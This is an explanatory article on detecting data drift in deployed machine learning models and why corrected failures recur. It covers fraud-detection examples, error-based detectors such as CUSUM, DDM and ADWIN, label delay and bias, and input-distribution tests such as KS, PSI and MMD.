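# Drift detection in deployed machine learning models and its effect on recurring failures

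## Drift, failures and what it means for a failure to recur

A machine learning model learns from past cases and then works on new ones. Drift detection means checking whether the new cases still resemble the old ones and whether the model still handles them correctly. It is part of monitoring, which *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes as the continuous observation of a system in use, through data that engineers collect from it and analyse. Operators check for drift because a model that passed its tests at launch can get worse even if nobody changes it. They also hope that a failure, once noticed and corrected, will not recur. Several steps lie between detecting drift and preventing a recurrence, and each can go wrong.

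A deployed model is one whose outputs people or other software use for real decisions. Its developers trained it on a fixed set of examples, but after launch it receives a continuing stream of new cases. To judge whether the stream has changed, the operator compares it with reference data, usually the training set or data from early deployment.

One example is a model that flags fraudulent card payments. Its inputs x, as listed in *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (Lucas and Jurgovsky, 2020), are the time and amount of the payment, how the cardholder proved their identity, the kind of merchant, and the cardholder's country and age. The correct output y is either "fraud" or "genuine", which human investigators decide after consulting the cardholder. This takes about a week on average in the data the paper discusses, so the model's performance on the latest payments is not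 yet known.

### Three ways the data can change

Drift is a change over time in any of three quantities that describe the stream. P(x) is the distribution of inputs, or how common each kind of payment is. P(y) gives the overall shares of fraudulent and genuine payments. P(y|x), which the model estimates, is the probability that a payment with features x is fraudulent.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Lucas and Jurgovsky give the example of cardholders whose buying habits change with the seasons while fraudsters behave as before. The mix of payments changes, but the probability that a given payment is fraudulent stays the same.

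In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) describes how this happens in payments. Honest customers buy more in good economic times, and when they cut back, the fraudulent share of purchases jumps even though the fraudsters are doing nothing new. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, point out that P(y|x) can also change. For example, a cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia but becomes much stronger evidence during an epidemic.

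Some invented figures show the size of the effect. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a certain pattern appears in half of all frauds and in 0.5% of genuine payments. A payment with the pattern is then fraudulent about 9% of the time. Raise the share of fraud to five in 1,000, leave everything else alone, and the figure becomes 33%. A model that still works from the old base rate will underrate every suspicious payment. (Lucas and Jurgovsky write their equation for this case with P(y|x) held fixed, which would really make it a kind of covariate shift. The definition that Lipton and colleagues use is the standard one.)

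Concept drift is a change in P(y|x) caused by a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, not merely by a new base rate. For example, when fraudsters adopt a new method, some kinds of payment that used to be innocent no longer are. Drift can affect only part of the stream. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, note that a new form of fraud changes the odds only for payments that resemble it, while older forms may continue unchanged. Such partial drift is easy to miss. If it affects one payment in a thousand, overall accuracy can fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point, even if the model gets all the affected payments wrong.

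Real streams often contain all three kinds of drift, and the terms for them overlap. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a widely used review, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs, which covers all three. Naveed and colleagues use "label drift" for a shift in the model's own predictions. A claim that a product "detects concept drift" therefore means little unless its maker specifies which quantity it tracks.

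### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift also varies in how quickly it happens. Webb and colleagues describe a data stream as a series of stable periods separated by periods of change, and they measure the distance between the distributions at any two moments. Drift is sudden if the transition from one stable period to the next takes no longer than a set short time, as in a market crash. It is gradual if the distribution moves by no more than a small set amount within any short window during the transition. Their example of slow change is the introduction of chips in payment cards. As more customers receive the new cards, new kinds of fraud become more common, until everybody has one and the change stops.

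*CaDrift* (2026) uses "gradual" for something else, a period in which old and new patterns both appear before the new one takes over. With either kind of drift, an operator may find no single day on which the data look clearly wrong.

Drift is recurring when a later stable period has the same distribution as an earlier one. Card payments show this pattern every week. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) examined Belgian transactions from March to May 2015 by training a classifier to tell which of two days a payment came from. Lucas and Jurgovsky report that for face-to-face payments, the days that were hard to tell apart formed calendar groups: ordinary weekdays, Sundays with public holidays, and Fridays with Saturdays. Every Sunday would therefore look like drift when compared with a reference set drawn only from weekdays.

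Some changes are so short that the model should be left unchanged. Webb and colleagues give the example of Cyber Monday, a single day of online discounts. A system that adjusts to it may lose accuracy afterwards if it cannot restore the old model.

### Drift without failure, and failure without drift

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, use separate statistical tests for drift and failure. The first compares the distribution of the data before and after deployment, and the second compares the model's performance. If M₀ is the model's score on the earlier data and M₁ its score on the later data, the second test checks whether M₀ − M₁ > τ, where τ is the largest drop the user will accept. Harmful shift is drift that pushes the error or risk above such a tolerance.

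Drift is often harmless. Suppose payments at toy shops surge in December, and the fraud model classifies them as accurately as other payments. The input distribution P(x) has changed, so a detector that monitors inputs will probably raise an alarm, but the error rate stays the same and there is nothing to repair. The same surge would be harmful for a model whose training data contained hardly any toy shops.

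A deployed model can also fail without drift. In August and early September 2025, Anthropic's language model, Claude, intermittently gave worse answers, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced this to three infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have. None of this required a change in what users asked, so a monitor that compared this month's questions with last month's would have given no warning.

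Broken data pipelines fall between the two. Naveed and colleagues list wrong formats, missing values and corrupted data among the common causes of bad predictions. If a bug starts to record amounts in cents where the model expects euros, the model's inputs change sharply while customers and fraudsters behave as before. A drift alarm would be correct, but retraining on the corrupted amounts would be a mistake, because the new model would be wrong as soon as an engineer fixed the bug.

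### Why a failure comes back

To count recurrences, an operator must first decide which failures are the same. A failure class is a set of failures that the operator treats as one kind, under a rule that should be set before counting starts. For the fraud model, one class might be "bursts of small online purchases on a stolen card that the model passed as genuine". A recurrence is a new failure in a class after the operator has deployed a correction for that class. Recurring drift can cause a recurrence, but so can several things unrelated to the calendar.

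The correction may have missed the cause. Suppose the missed bursts all came through one new shopping platform, and the team retrained the model on more examples from that platform. If the model missed them because the "time since last payment" input arrived out of date, it will miss bursts on the next platform too. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives this problem a formal basis by showing that changes in different parts of the process that generates the data can look alike in the joint distribution and still need different adaptation.

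In Barboza and colleagues' medical example, disease severity is a hidden common cause that makes patients both more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. When the mix of severe and mild cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery can change too, even though the treatment works as well as before. A model updated on the new data may simply learn the new correlation, which leaves it vulnerable to the next change in the mix. Barboza and colleagues use proofs and simulated data streams to show that this can happen, but they don't establish how often it does in deployed systems.

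A failure can also recur because the correction worked only in some conditions. A team that tests its new fraud model on two weeks of ordinary weekdays learns little about how it will perform on public holidays, when the shoppers and the shops are different. The failure appears to be gone, then returns on the holiday. Dolin and colleagues warn that a model's mean performance can mask a decline in particular groups of patients. It can also hide the fact that a correction helped most cases but left one group as badly off as before.

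A later update may also undo a sound correction. Fraud teams commonly retrain on a sliding window of recent data, which drops the oldest examples. Once a fraud method falls out of use, its examples leave the window and the next model may not learn to recognise it. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) observes that new fraudsters also try old strategies, so this gap matters. One early solution was to keep the old models. Lucas and Jurgovsky describe FLORA4, a 1996 system that trained new classifiers on recent data and stored those that had stopped performing well, in case they became useful again. Neural networks can lose old abilities more directly through catastrophic forgetting, when further training on new data overwrites them.

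Different causes can produce the same outward failure. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, reports that Anthropic fixed two separate bugs in its Claude models. One degraded a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and the other affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from 26 August to 5 September. A Sonnet 4 user who received a bad answer on 5 September could reasonably have concluded that the first fix had failed. That answer counts as a recurrence if failures are classed by symptom, but as a new failure if they are classed by cause, because the first fix had worked. Both classifications are defensible, so a reported recurrence rate depends heavily on which one is used.

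### Software fixes, retraining and continual learning

A failure can be fixed in three different ways. One is a hand-written software fix, in which an engineer changes the code around the model but leaves its weights, the numbers it learned in training, as they were. For the fraud model, this could be a rule that holds any card after its fourth small online purchase in ten minutes. Such a rule is easy to inspect and does exactly what its author wrote, so a fraudster who stops at three purchases gets past it. A software fix is also the only sensible remedy when software caused the failure, as with Claude's misrouted requests, which further training would not have sent to the right servers.

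Full retraining fits a new model from scratch on a chosen set of data. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes periodic retraining, which runs on a schedule, from informed retraining, which runs when a drift detector signals drift. It separately distinguishes the sliding window from the full-history approach, which keeps adding new examples to the old. Because the whole model is new, its output may change for any payment, including payments unrelated to the failure.

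Continual learning trains a model's existing weights further on new data while trying to preserve what the model could already do. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (2024) presents it as a response to forgetting within the wider work on adapting to drift. Whether to do this or train a new model depends partly on how much the data have changed. For sudden drift, Webb and colleagues suggest refining the old model when the change is small, and say it may be best to abandon it when the change is large. Their advice concerns accuracy on the new data, but an operator who also cares about old failures has reason to keep the old examples even after a large change, since some of those cases may return.

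### The monitoring loop

The work forms a loop: detect, diagnose, update, release and count failures again. Dolin and colleagues propose a version of the first half for clinical models. The team first tests for a change in the data and, if it finds one, tests for a drop in performance. If performance has dropped, the team identifies the affected patients, collects correct labels for them and recalibrates the model. This sequence would miss a failure that occurs without drift, because the team tests performance only after finding a change in the data, so an operator also needs some direct check on results.

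Anthropic followed most of the loop in public when it handled the Claude bugs. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company first reported that it was investigating. On 12 September it said that it had identified the root causes, deployed a mitigation for each and was still monitoring. It marked the incident as resolved on 17 September. Five days without a reported recurrence are only weak evidence that the fixes worked, because the fault had been intermittent for weeks.

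Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. NIST, the US standards institute, held three workshops on the subject in 2025 and recorded repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring (NIST, 2026).

Counting failures again after a correction is probably the easiest step to skip, because the alarm has stopped and the team has moved on. The team keeps the failure class as the operator defined it before the correction, and records both the number of new cases and the number of occasions on which they could have occurred. If missed bursts fall by half in a month when online payments also fell by half, the correction has had no measurable effect. If the failures return, the team has to diagnose them again and find out whether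 it misread the cause, tested too narrowly, overwrote its own repair or met a new fault with a familiar symptom.

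## Detecting drift from the model's errors

The most direct sign that a deployed model has got worse is that it makes more mistakes. If the operator learns the correct output for each case t, they can record an error value e_t, which is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. It is hard to tell a run of bad luck from a lasting rise in the error rate. The methods below all need correct outputs, or labels. Tests on unlabelled inputs do not, and some risk monitors need only a few labels, which they combine with the model's predictions.

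### CUSUM, worked by hand

E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954. It keeps a running score S that starts at zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − p₀ − k)

Here p₀ is the model's normal error rate and k is an allowance for small rises that the operator does not care about. A common choice for k is half the rise the operator wants to catch. The detector raises an alarm when the score S_t exceeds a threshold h. Every error raises the score by 1 − p₀ − k, and every correct answer lowers it by p₀ + k. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long period with few errors does not delay a later alarm.

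With p₀ = 0.1 and k = 0.1, an error adds 0.8 and a correct answer subtracts 0.2. In the invented stream below, the true error rate jumps from 10% to 50% after case 10.

| Case | Model's answer | S_t |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | correct | 0, 0 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.8 |
| 4 | correct | 0.6 |
| 5 | wrong | 1.4 |
| 6–10 | correct | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 |
| 11 | wrong | 1.2 |
| 12 | correct | 1.0 |
| 13 | wrong | 1.8 |
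| 14 | wrong | 2.6 |
| 15 | correct | 2.4 |
| 16 | wrong | 3.2 |

With h = 1, the detector raises a false alarm at case 5, where two errors fell close together by chance. If the team finds nothing wrong and resets the score to zero, it next passes 1 at case 13, the third case after the change. With h = 3, there is no false alarm, but the true alarm doesn't come until case 16, the sixth case after the change.

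A single stream may be unrepresentative, but the long-run averages for these settings can be calculated exactly. With h = 1, a model whose error rate stays at 10% triggers a false alarm about every 46 cases, and a jump to 50% takes about 4 cases to detect from a score of zero. With h = 3, false alarms occur about every 1,250 cases and detection takes about 11. A higher threshold therefore makes false alarms much rarer and delays detection only modestly, as long as the jump is large. If the error rate rose only to 20%, which equals p₀ + k, the score would have no upward tendency, and an alarm would occur only after a chance cluster of errors.

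Raising the alarm threshold can harm detection more in other monitors. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulated one for financial models. Raising its threshold from 3 to 4 increased the mean detection delay from 18 batches to 35, and at a threshold of 5 it missed 20% of drifts.

These calculations also assume that errors occur independently, which real errors often do not. Prati and de Faria (*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, 2026) set their detectors to give false alarms in 5% of runs on shuffled records of electricity prices and airline flights. When they replayed the records in their original order, without adding any change, the detectors raised alarms in 68% to 99% of runs. Clustered errors explained part of this increase, and real drift in the records probably explained much of the rest. An operator who sets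 h on shuffled data is likely to get many more alarms than planned.

### The Drift Detection Method

CUSUM needs a normal error rate fixed in advance. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, removed that requirement with the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which takes the model's own best period as the standard. After i cases, DDM computes the error rate so far, p_i, and its standard deviation, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). It stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest, and then applies two levels:

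- warning, when p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2s_min
- alarm, when p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min

When the error rate reaches the warning level, the system starts saving new cases. If the rate then reaches the alarm level, the system trains a new model on the cases saved since the warning and discards the older cases. If the rate drops back below the warning level first, the system treats the warning as false and keeps the current model.

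Suppose the model got 10% of its first 900 cases wrong. Then s_min is 0.01, the warning level is 0.12 and the alarm level is 0.13. If the error rate doubles to 20%, DDM needs about 230 more cases to raise an alarm, because p_i averages over all cases, including those before the change. DDM reacts more slowly after a longer stable period. After 9,000 cases at the original 10% error rate, it takes about 610 cases to detect the same doubling, even though the alarm level is lower, at about 0.109.

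Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets with three kinds of model. On one dataset with sudden changes, a neural network's final error rate fell from 48.9% without detection to 1.9% with it. A perceptron, a much simpler model, gained little from detection on most datasets and did slightly worse with it on three. On Australian electricity prices, a decision tree trained on the period that DDM selected had a 10.4% error rate on the last day, against 18.7% for a tree trained on all the data. Nobody knew whether or when those prices had drifted, so the result shows that DDM chose useful training data but not that its alarms were correct.

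### ADWIN's adaptive window

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, dealt with the burden of old successes by discarding them. Their method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent error values that grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks when it changes. As new values arrive, ADWIN tries different ways to cut the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the average error in the two parts differs by more than a limit ε, it drops old values, and the operator can treat the cut as an alarm. In the basic version the limit is

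ε = √( (1/2m) · ln(4n/δ) ), with m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) and n = n₀ + n₁

where δ is the risk of a false cut that the operator accepts. With δ = 0.05, 800 older cases and 200 newer ones, the error rate has to move by about 19 percentage points before ADWIN cuts the window. With 8,000 and 2,000, a move of 6.5 points is enough. Small changes therefore need many cases, but the operator no longer has to guess how fast the world will change. Bifet and Gavaldà also proved bounds on the rates of false alarms and missed changes, and gave a second version that saves time and memory.

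### When the error rate rises and the model is no worse

All three detectors usually monitor the overall error rate, which label shift alone can change. Suppose a model catches 90% of frauds and correctly passes 70% of genuine payments. If half the payments are fraudulent, it misclassifies 20% of all payments. If fraud falls to 5% of payments, it misclassifies 29%, although its accuracy on each class hasn't changed. When Prati and de Faria ran DDM on a simulated model with these two rates, label shift raised the chance of a false alarm by up to 70 percentage points. With a model equally accurate on both classes, label shift caused no extra alarms.

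Their remedy is to track two rates separately: recall, the share of frauds that the model catches, and specificity, the share of genuine payments that it passes. Their detectors, which kept a separate memory for each class, raised no extra alarms under label shift. However, they often missed changes in the rare class when it had few cases. A 20-point fall in recall set off an alarm in only 19% of runs when about 25 positive cases followed the change, and in 85% when about 250 did. A team that confirms five frauds a day would need about 50 days to collect 250.

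A detector that monitors only the overall error rate can miss rare failures entirely, rather than just detect them late. On a public dataset of 284,807 card transactions, a standard decision tree for data streams never predicted fraud. Its error rate was still tiny because nearly all the transactions were genuine, so such a detector would not have raised an alarm.

### Late labels

A detector that relies on the model's errors cannot respond to an error until someone confirms it, so the label delay adds to the detection delay. *DT-GOL* (2026) gives an example in which drift occurs at case 5,000 and labels arrive 500 cases late. Until case 5,500, every label that arrives describes the old conditions, so the measured error rate looks normal while the model is failing. If fraud labels take a week, the detector receives the errors from a one-day sale days after it ends.

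*When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) measures this risk by dividing the label delay by the length of the drift. It treats a ratio of 0.25 as safe, because the labels arrive before the new conditions have replaced the old. At a ratio of 2, the conditions that produced a case are gone by the time its label arrives. Operators can therefore tolerate longer delays when their data change more slowly.

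When labels arrive very late, a drift alarm may come too late to help. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a detector that fires when a model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, drops more than 5% from its starting level. Precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 during the simulation. With instant labels, the detector fired soon after the decline began, and with a one-week delay, it lagged by several steps. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it had not fired by the time the simulation ended.

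Label delays can also distort performance estimates if they differ between classes. A missed fraud looks like a genuine payment until the cardholder complains, so a team that counts unreported payments as genuine will always overestimate how well its model did in the latest week. Waiting for confirmed labels avoids that mistake, but estimates based on few labels can still be inaccurate. In one simulated run where positive cases took 60 steps to confirm and negative cases took 5, Prati and de Faria measured a recall of 86% when the true figure was 71%. Over 200 runs with the same delays, the average bias in recall was close to zero, provided that every label eventually arrived.

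### Missing and selected labels

Many labels never arrive, and the model's own decisions often determine which ones do. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) notes that investigators check only a small set of transactions promptly. The transactions they label are those that raised an alert, according to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*. Investigators therefore soon learn how many alerts were mistaken, but they learn about missed frauds only from later complaints. If fraudsters adopt a method that the model never flags, the investigators' labels will show no rise in errors.

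Automatic blocking can hide false positives. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes systems in which nobody verifies the payments that the model classified as fraud, so refusing a genuine customer is not recorded as an error. Prati and de Faria simulated a lender with a similar problem, which learned the outcome of every case it approved but of only a random sample of those it rejected. Measured recall was on average 43 percentage points too low, because every fraud the model missed got a label but only some of those it caught did.

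The bias changes whenever the team changes the model, the alert threshold or the number of investigators, which matters because a drift detector measures change; a constant bias would do limited harm. After a correction, the measured error rate can rise or fall just because the team is checking different payments, so selected labels are a poor basis for deciding whether a failure has gone away.

A random audit largely solves this. The team checks a few randomly chosen payments, whatever the model decided, and weights each one by the inverse of its chance of being checked. If the team checks one rejected payment in 50, each checked one counts as 50. In the lender simulation, this weighting cut the bias in estimated recall to 3 points, but the estimates varied about five times as much from run to run as those from Prati and de Faria's own correction, which fills in missing labels with calibrated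 predictions. Weighting also fails if the assumed chances are wrong. In one such test, it overstated recall by 23 points.

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) reached similar conclusions with medical models. Labels missing completely at random caused no bias, but when a model's alerts affected which labels were missing, the model looked up to 20% worse at distinguishing positive from negative cases, perhaps enough for a team to scrap a sound model.

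The number of labels matters as well as which cases are labeled. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) found that a model updated with labels for 5% of cases stayed about as accurate as one updated with labels for all of them. Yet drift detectors that relied on few, late labels performed poorly. A team can therefore fail to detect drift even when it has enough labels to keep its model up to date.

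### "Time to Retrain?" and cheaper labels

*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) presents CDSeer, a detector designed to reduce the number of labels that error-based detection needs. It is built around a second model, called the inspector, which supplies substitute labels.

CDSeer groups similar cases among the latest 1,000 into clusters and picks a few from each for experts to label. It then spreads these labels to nearby unlabelled cases and retrains the inspector on the result. For every new case, it compares the inspector's answer with the deployed model's. A standard detector monitors how often the two disagree and raises an alarm if the rate climbs. A rising rate should indicate drift because the inspector reflects recent conditions while the deployed model still reflects old ones. The detector used in these tests was Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM.

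The main industrial test used a month of Ericsson router data with two known drifts, both caused by equipment upgrades. The deployed model predicted network congestion. Pham and colleagues compared CDSeer with ECHO, an earlier method that also uses partial labels, and with Page-Hinkley, which was given every label.

| Detector | Cases labelled | Alarms that were correct | Drifts found | Accuracy of the deployed model |
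|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 96.56% |
| Page-Hinkley | 100% | 100% | 50% | 97.88% |
| ECHO | 48.1% | 14.3% | 100% | 94.60% |
| CDSeer | 0.6% | 71.4% | 100% | 96.76% |

The abstract's "57.1% improvement in precision" is a rise of 57.1 percentage points, from 14.3% to 71.4%. CDSeer made only 80 requests for labels during the month, compared with ECHO's 22,459. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points, but it is a weak measure here because congestion made up less than 4.1% of the cases, so a model that never predicted congestion would score about 96%.

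The detection figures are also uncertain because they are based on only two drifts. CDSeer's precision on the router data ranged from 57.1% to 100% depending on its window and memory sizes, and the setting with perfect precision found only 60% of the drifts. On three public datasets, nobody knew when the drifts had occurred, so Pham and colleagues treated Page-Hinkley's alarms as the true drifts. On Google's records of failed computing jobs, 17.6% of CDSeer's alarms matched Page-Hinkley's. This figure measures only agreement between the two detectors, and Page-Hinkley had missed half of the known drifts in the router data.

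On the three datasets with known drifts, Page-Hinkley raised no false alarms but missed half the drifts on two of them. This is the opposite of a common complaint about current error-based detectors, that they miss few drifts but raise many false alarms (Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald, 2023). Either fault can appear, depending on the threshold and the data.

CDSeer reduces the number of labels needed but cannot shorten the wait for them. An investigator can label a card transaction the same day by phoning the cardholder, but no expert can yet know whether a new loan will default. No published study appears to have repeated the Ericsson test, and outsiders cannot rerun it because the data are proprietary. Later research has studied related problems. Prati and de Faria measured label bias, and *When to Retrain* (2026) examines the choice of retraining policy under limits on budget and delay.

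### Bringing back an old model

DDM trains a new model after an alarm and discards the old one, which is wasteful if the old conditions return. FLORA3, the forerunner of FLORA4, introduced the reuse of stored models. *Evaluating k-NN in the Classification of Data Streams with Concept Drift* (2022) names RCD and ECPF as later systems that do the same.

The simplest such system saves each model when conditions change. After the next alarm, it runs the saved models on the cases labelled since the warning. If one does clearly better than the current model, the system puts it back into service. Otherwise, it trains a new one. A shop whose fraud pattern changes every December could have last December's model working again after a few hundred labels, without collecting enough fraud cases to train from scratch.

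The choice still depends on getting fair labels quickly. On 50 labelled cases, a model with a 10% error rate makes 5 mistakes on average and one with a 15% error rate makes 7.5, so the worse model will often look better by chance. A return to earlier conditions can also be harder to detect. In Prati and de Faria's simulations, their detector caught 86% of sudden drifts that lasted and 70% of those in which earlier conditions returned.

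Reusing a stored model also brings back any faults corrected since it was saved. Suppose a team saves its December model, discovers in March that the model misses bursts of small purchases, and corrects only the version in service. When the system reuses the December model the following winter, it will miss those bursts again. To prevent this, the team has to apply each later correction to the stored models or test them for known failures before putting them back into service.

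## Detecting drift from inputs alone

A fraud team that waits a week for labels can still check right away whether this morning's payments resemble the ones the model was trained on. Tests on inputs can therefore raise an alarm before anyone knows whether the model is making more mistakes. But because these tests don't use labels, they can't show whether a change is harmful.

Each test compares a reference set with a window of recent cases. *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) describes two common kinds of reference. A fixed reference holds data from the start of a stable period, while a sliding reference holds the cases that have just left the recent window. A sliding reference can miss slow drift because it moves with the data, whereas the difference from a fixed reference builds up over time. After a permanent change,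 however, a fixed reference keeps producing alarms until somebody replaces it. A larger window makes a test's results steadier but delays its alarms. None of the papers that Lukats and colleagues reviewed discussed how to choose the window size.

### Tests on one feature at a time

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, or KS test, compares the values of one numeric feature, such as the payment amount. For any amount z, let F_ref(z) be the share of reference payments at or below z, and F_new(z) the same share among recent payments. The test finds the largest gap between the two:

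D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

With n reference cases and m recent ones, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level when D exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)). If 50% of the reference payments were for €20 or less and 62% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.12. With 100 cases in each sample, the threshold is about 0.19, so a gap of 0.12 could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each, the threshold is about 0.06, and the same gap raises an alarm.

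The population stability index, or PSI, measures the size of a change without testing whether chance could explain it. The team divides a feature into bins and compares each bin's reference share r_i with its current share a_i:

PSI = Σ (a_i − r_i) × ln(a_i / r_i)

Suppose payments used to be split evenly between online and in shops, and are now 60% online and 40% in shops. The population stability index (PSI) is 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5) + (−0.1) × ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.018 + 0.022, or about 0.04. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) gives 0.2 as the standard industry threshold. The split would have to reach about 72/28 to cross it. The PSI ignores any movement within a bin, and an empty bin makes the logarithm infinite, so software has to replace the zero with a small number.

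Both measures give little weight to rare cases, so they can miss changes that matter for fraud detection. Suppose payments above €5,000, the riskiest group, rise from 0.1% of the total to 1%, while the mix of smaller payments stays the same. D is only 0.009, less than half the KS threshold for two samples of 10,000. If the payments above €5,000 have their own bin, the PSI is about 0.02, which is also too low to trigger an alarm.

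A small change in a feature can also affect a model's predictions more than its size suggests. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added random noise to COMPAS, a dataset used to study predictions of reoffending. A per-feature detector missed a subtle change in the age column, although the model's false positive rate rose.

### Tests on all the features together

Testing each feature separately misses changes in how features combine. Suppose the reference data contains equal numbers of small and large payments, with all the small ones made by day and all the large ones at night. If the pattern later reverses, half the payments are still small and half are still made by day, so D and the PSI are zero for both features.

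Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, detects this kind of change because it compares whole cases. It uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two cases from 1 for identical ones down towards 0. It then combines three averages:

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the recent set) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If the sets come from the same distribution, the three terms roughly cancel. In the day-and-night example, suppose two payments score 1 if they match on both features, 0.5 if they differ on one and 0.25 if they differ on both. Within each set, half the pairs match on both features and half differ on both, so the average is 0.625. A reference payment and a recent one always differ on exactly one feature, so the average between the sets is 0.5. MMD² is 0.625 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.25. To judge whether chance could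 produce such a value, the software pools the cases, splits them at random many times and recalculates MMD² for each split. It raises an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the values from the random splits.

MMD takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of cases, and 10,000 cases contain about 50 million pairs. Its results also depend heavily on the kernel. Singh shifted one of 14 features, a person's age, by up to 20 years. MMD with its default kernel detected almost nothing, while the KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift. One likely reason for MMD's poor result is that the 13 unchanged features made up most of the distance between cases.

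Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested a version that trains this domain classifier on half the reference cases and half the recent ones, then measures its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, and with equal numbers of old and new cases it will be right about half the time. On 1,000 held-out cases, an accuracy above about 52.6% would then occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

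A domain classifier can detect complicated changes without a hand-chosen kernel, but it needs enough cases to learn from. Zafar and colleagues also point out that it signals drift without showing which features changed. Rabanser and colleagues partly address this by listing the recent cases that the classifier most confidently identifies as new. If these all come from one shopping platform, an engineer can start investigating there.

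### Tests on the model's outputs

A team can also test the model's outputs, such as its fraud scores, instead of its inputs. A KS test can compare this week's scores with those from the reference period. If the model gives only a class, a chi-squared test can compare how often it predicts each class. This test sums (O − E)²/E over every cell in a table of old and new counts, where O is the observed count and E is the count expected if nothing had changed.

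For the move from 50/50 to 60/40, the chi-squared statistic is 2.0 with 100 cases per sample and 20.2 with 1,000. The 5% threshold is 3.84 for both sample sizes, so the change is statistically significant only with the larger samples. The PSI is about 0.04 either way.

Output tests work well for label shift. Take the model from the earlier example, which catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 30% of genuine payments. If fraud falls from half of all payments to 5%, the share that the model flags falls from 60% to 33%, and a chi-squared test will detect the drop without any labels. Lipton and colleagues showed that under label shift, a change in the inputs always appears in the predictions if the model's confusion matrix is invertible. This matrix records how often the model predicts each class for each true class. With two classes, it is invertible as long as the model flags frauds and genuine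 payments at different rates.

This guarantee does not hold outside label shift. For example, if the model gives a new kind of fraud the same low scores as ordinary shopping, the distribution of scores barely changes.

None of these tests can detect pure concept drift. If P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same, the distribution of a fixed model's outputs stays the same too. Lukats and colleagues note that detectors that use only the features can detect a change in P(y|x) only if the inputs also shift. If fraudsters learned to imitate ordinary purchases exactly, these tests would raise no alarm, and the change could be detected only once the labels arrived.

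### The "Failing Loudly" experiments

*Failing Loudly* was an early broad comparison of these methods. Rabanser and colleagues altered test images from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), by adding noise, rotating pictures, removing part of one class or making adversarial changes designed to fool a model. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each method detected at the 5% significance level.

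| Method | 10 cases | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the outputs worked best overall, even for shifts that violated the method's label-shift assumption. One likely reason is that a ten-class classifier reduces hundreds or thousands of pixels to ten numbers, which require only ten tests and a milder correction for multiple testing. But even with 10,000 cases, output tests detected slight noise only 10% of the time. They detected the removal of images of one class 7% of the time with 100 cases and 70% of the time with 10,000.

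The tests also detected a shift between the training and test sets of the unaltered MNIST data, with a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed) of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, but this did not harm the classifier. To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggested labelling the most unusual new cases and checking the model on them, an early form of the methods for estimating performance loss.

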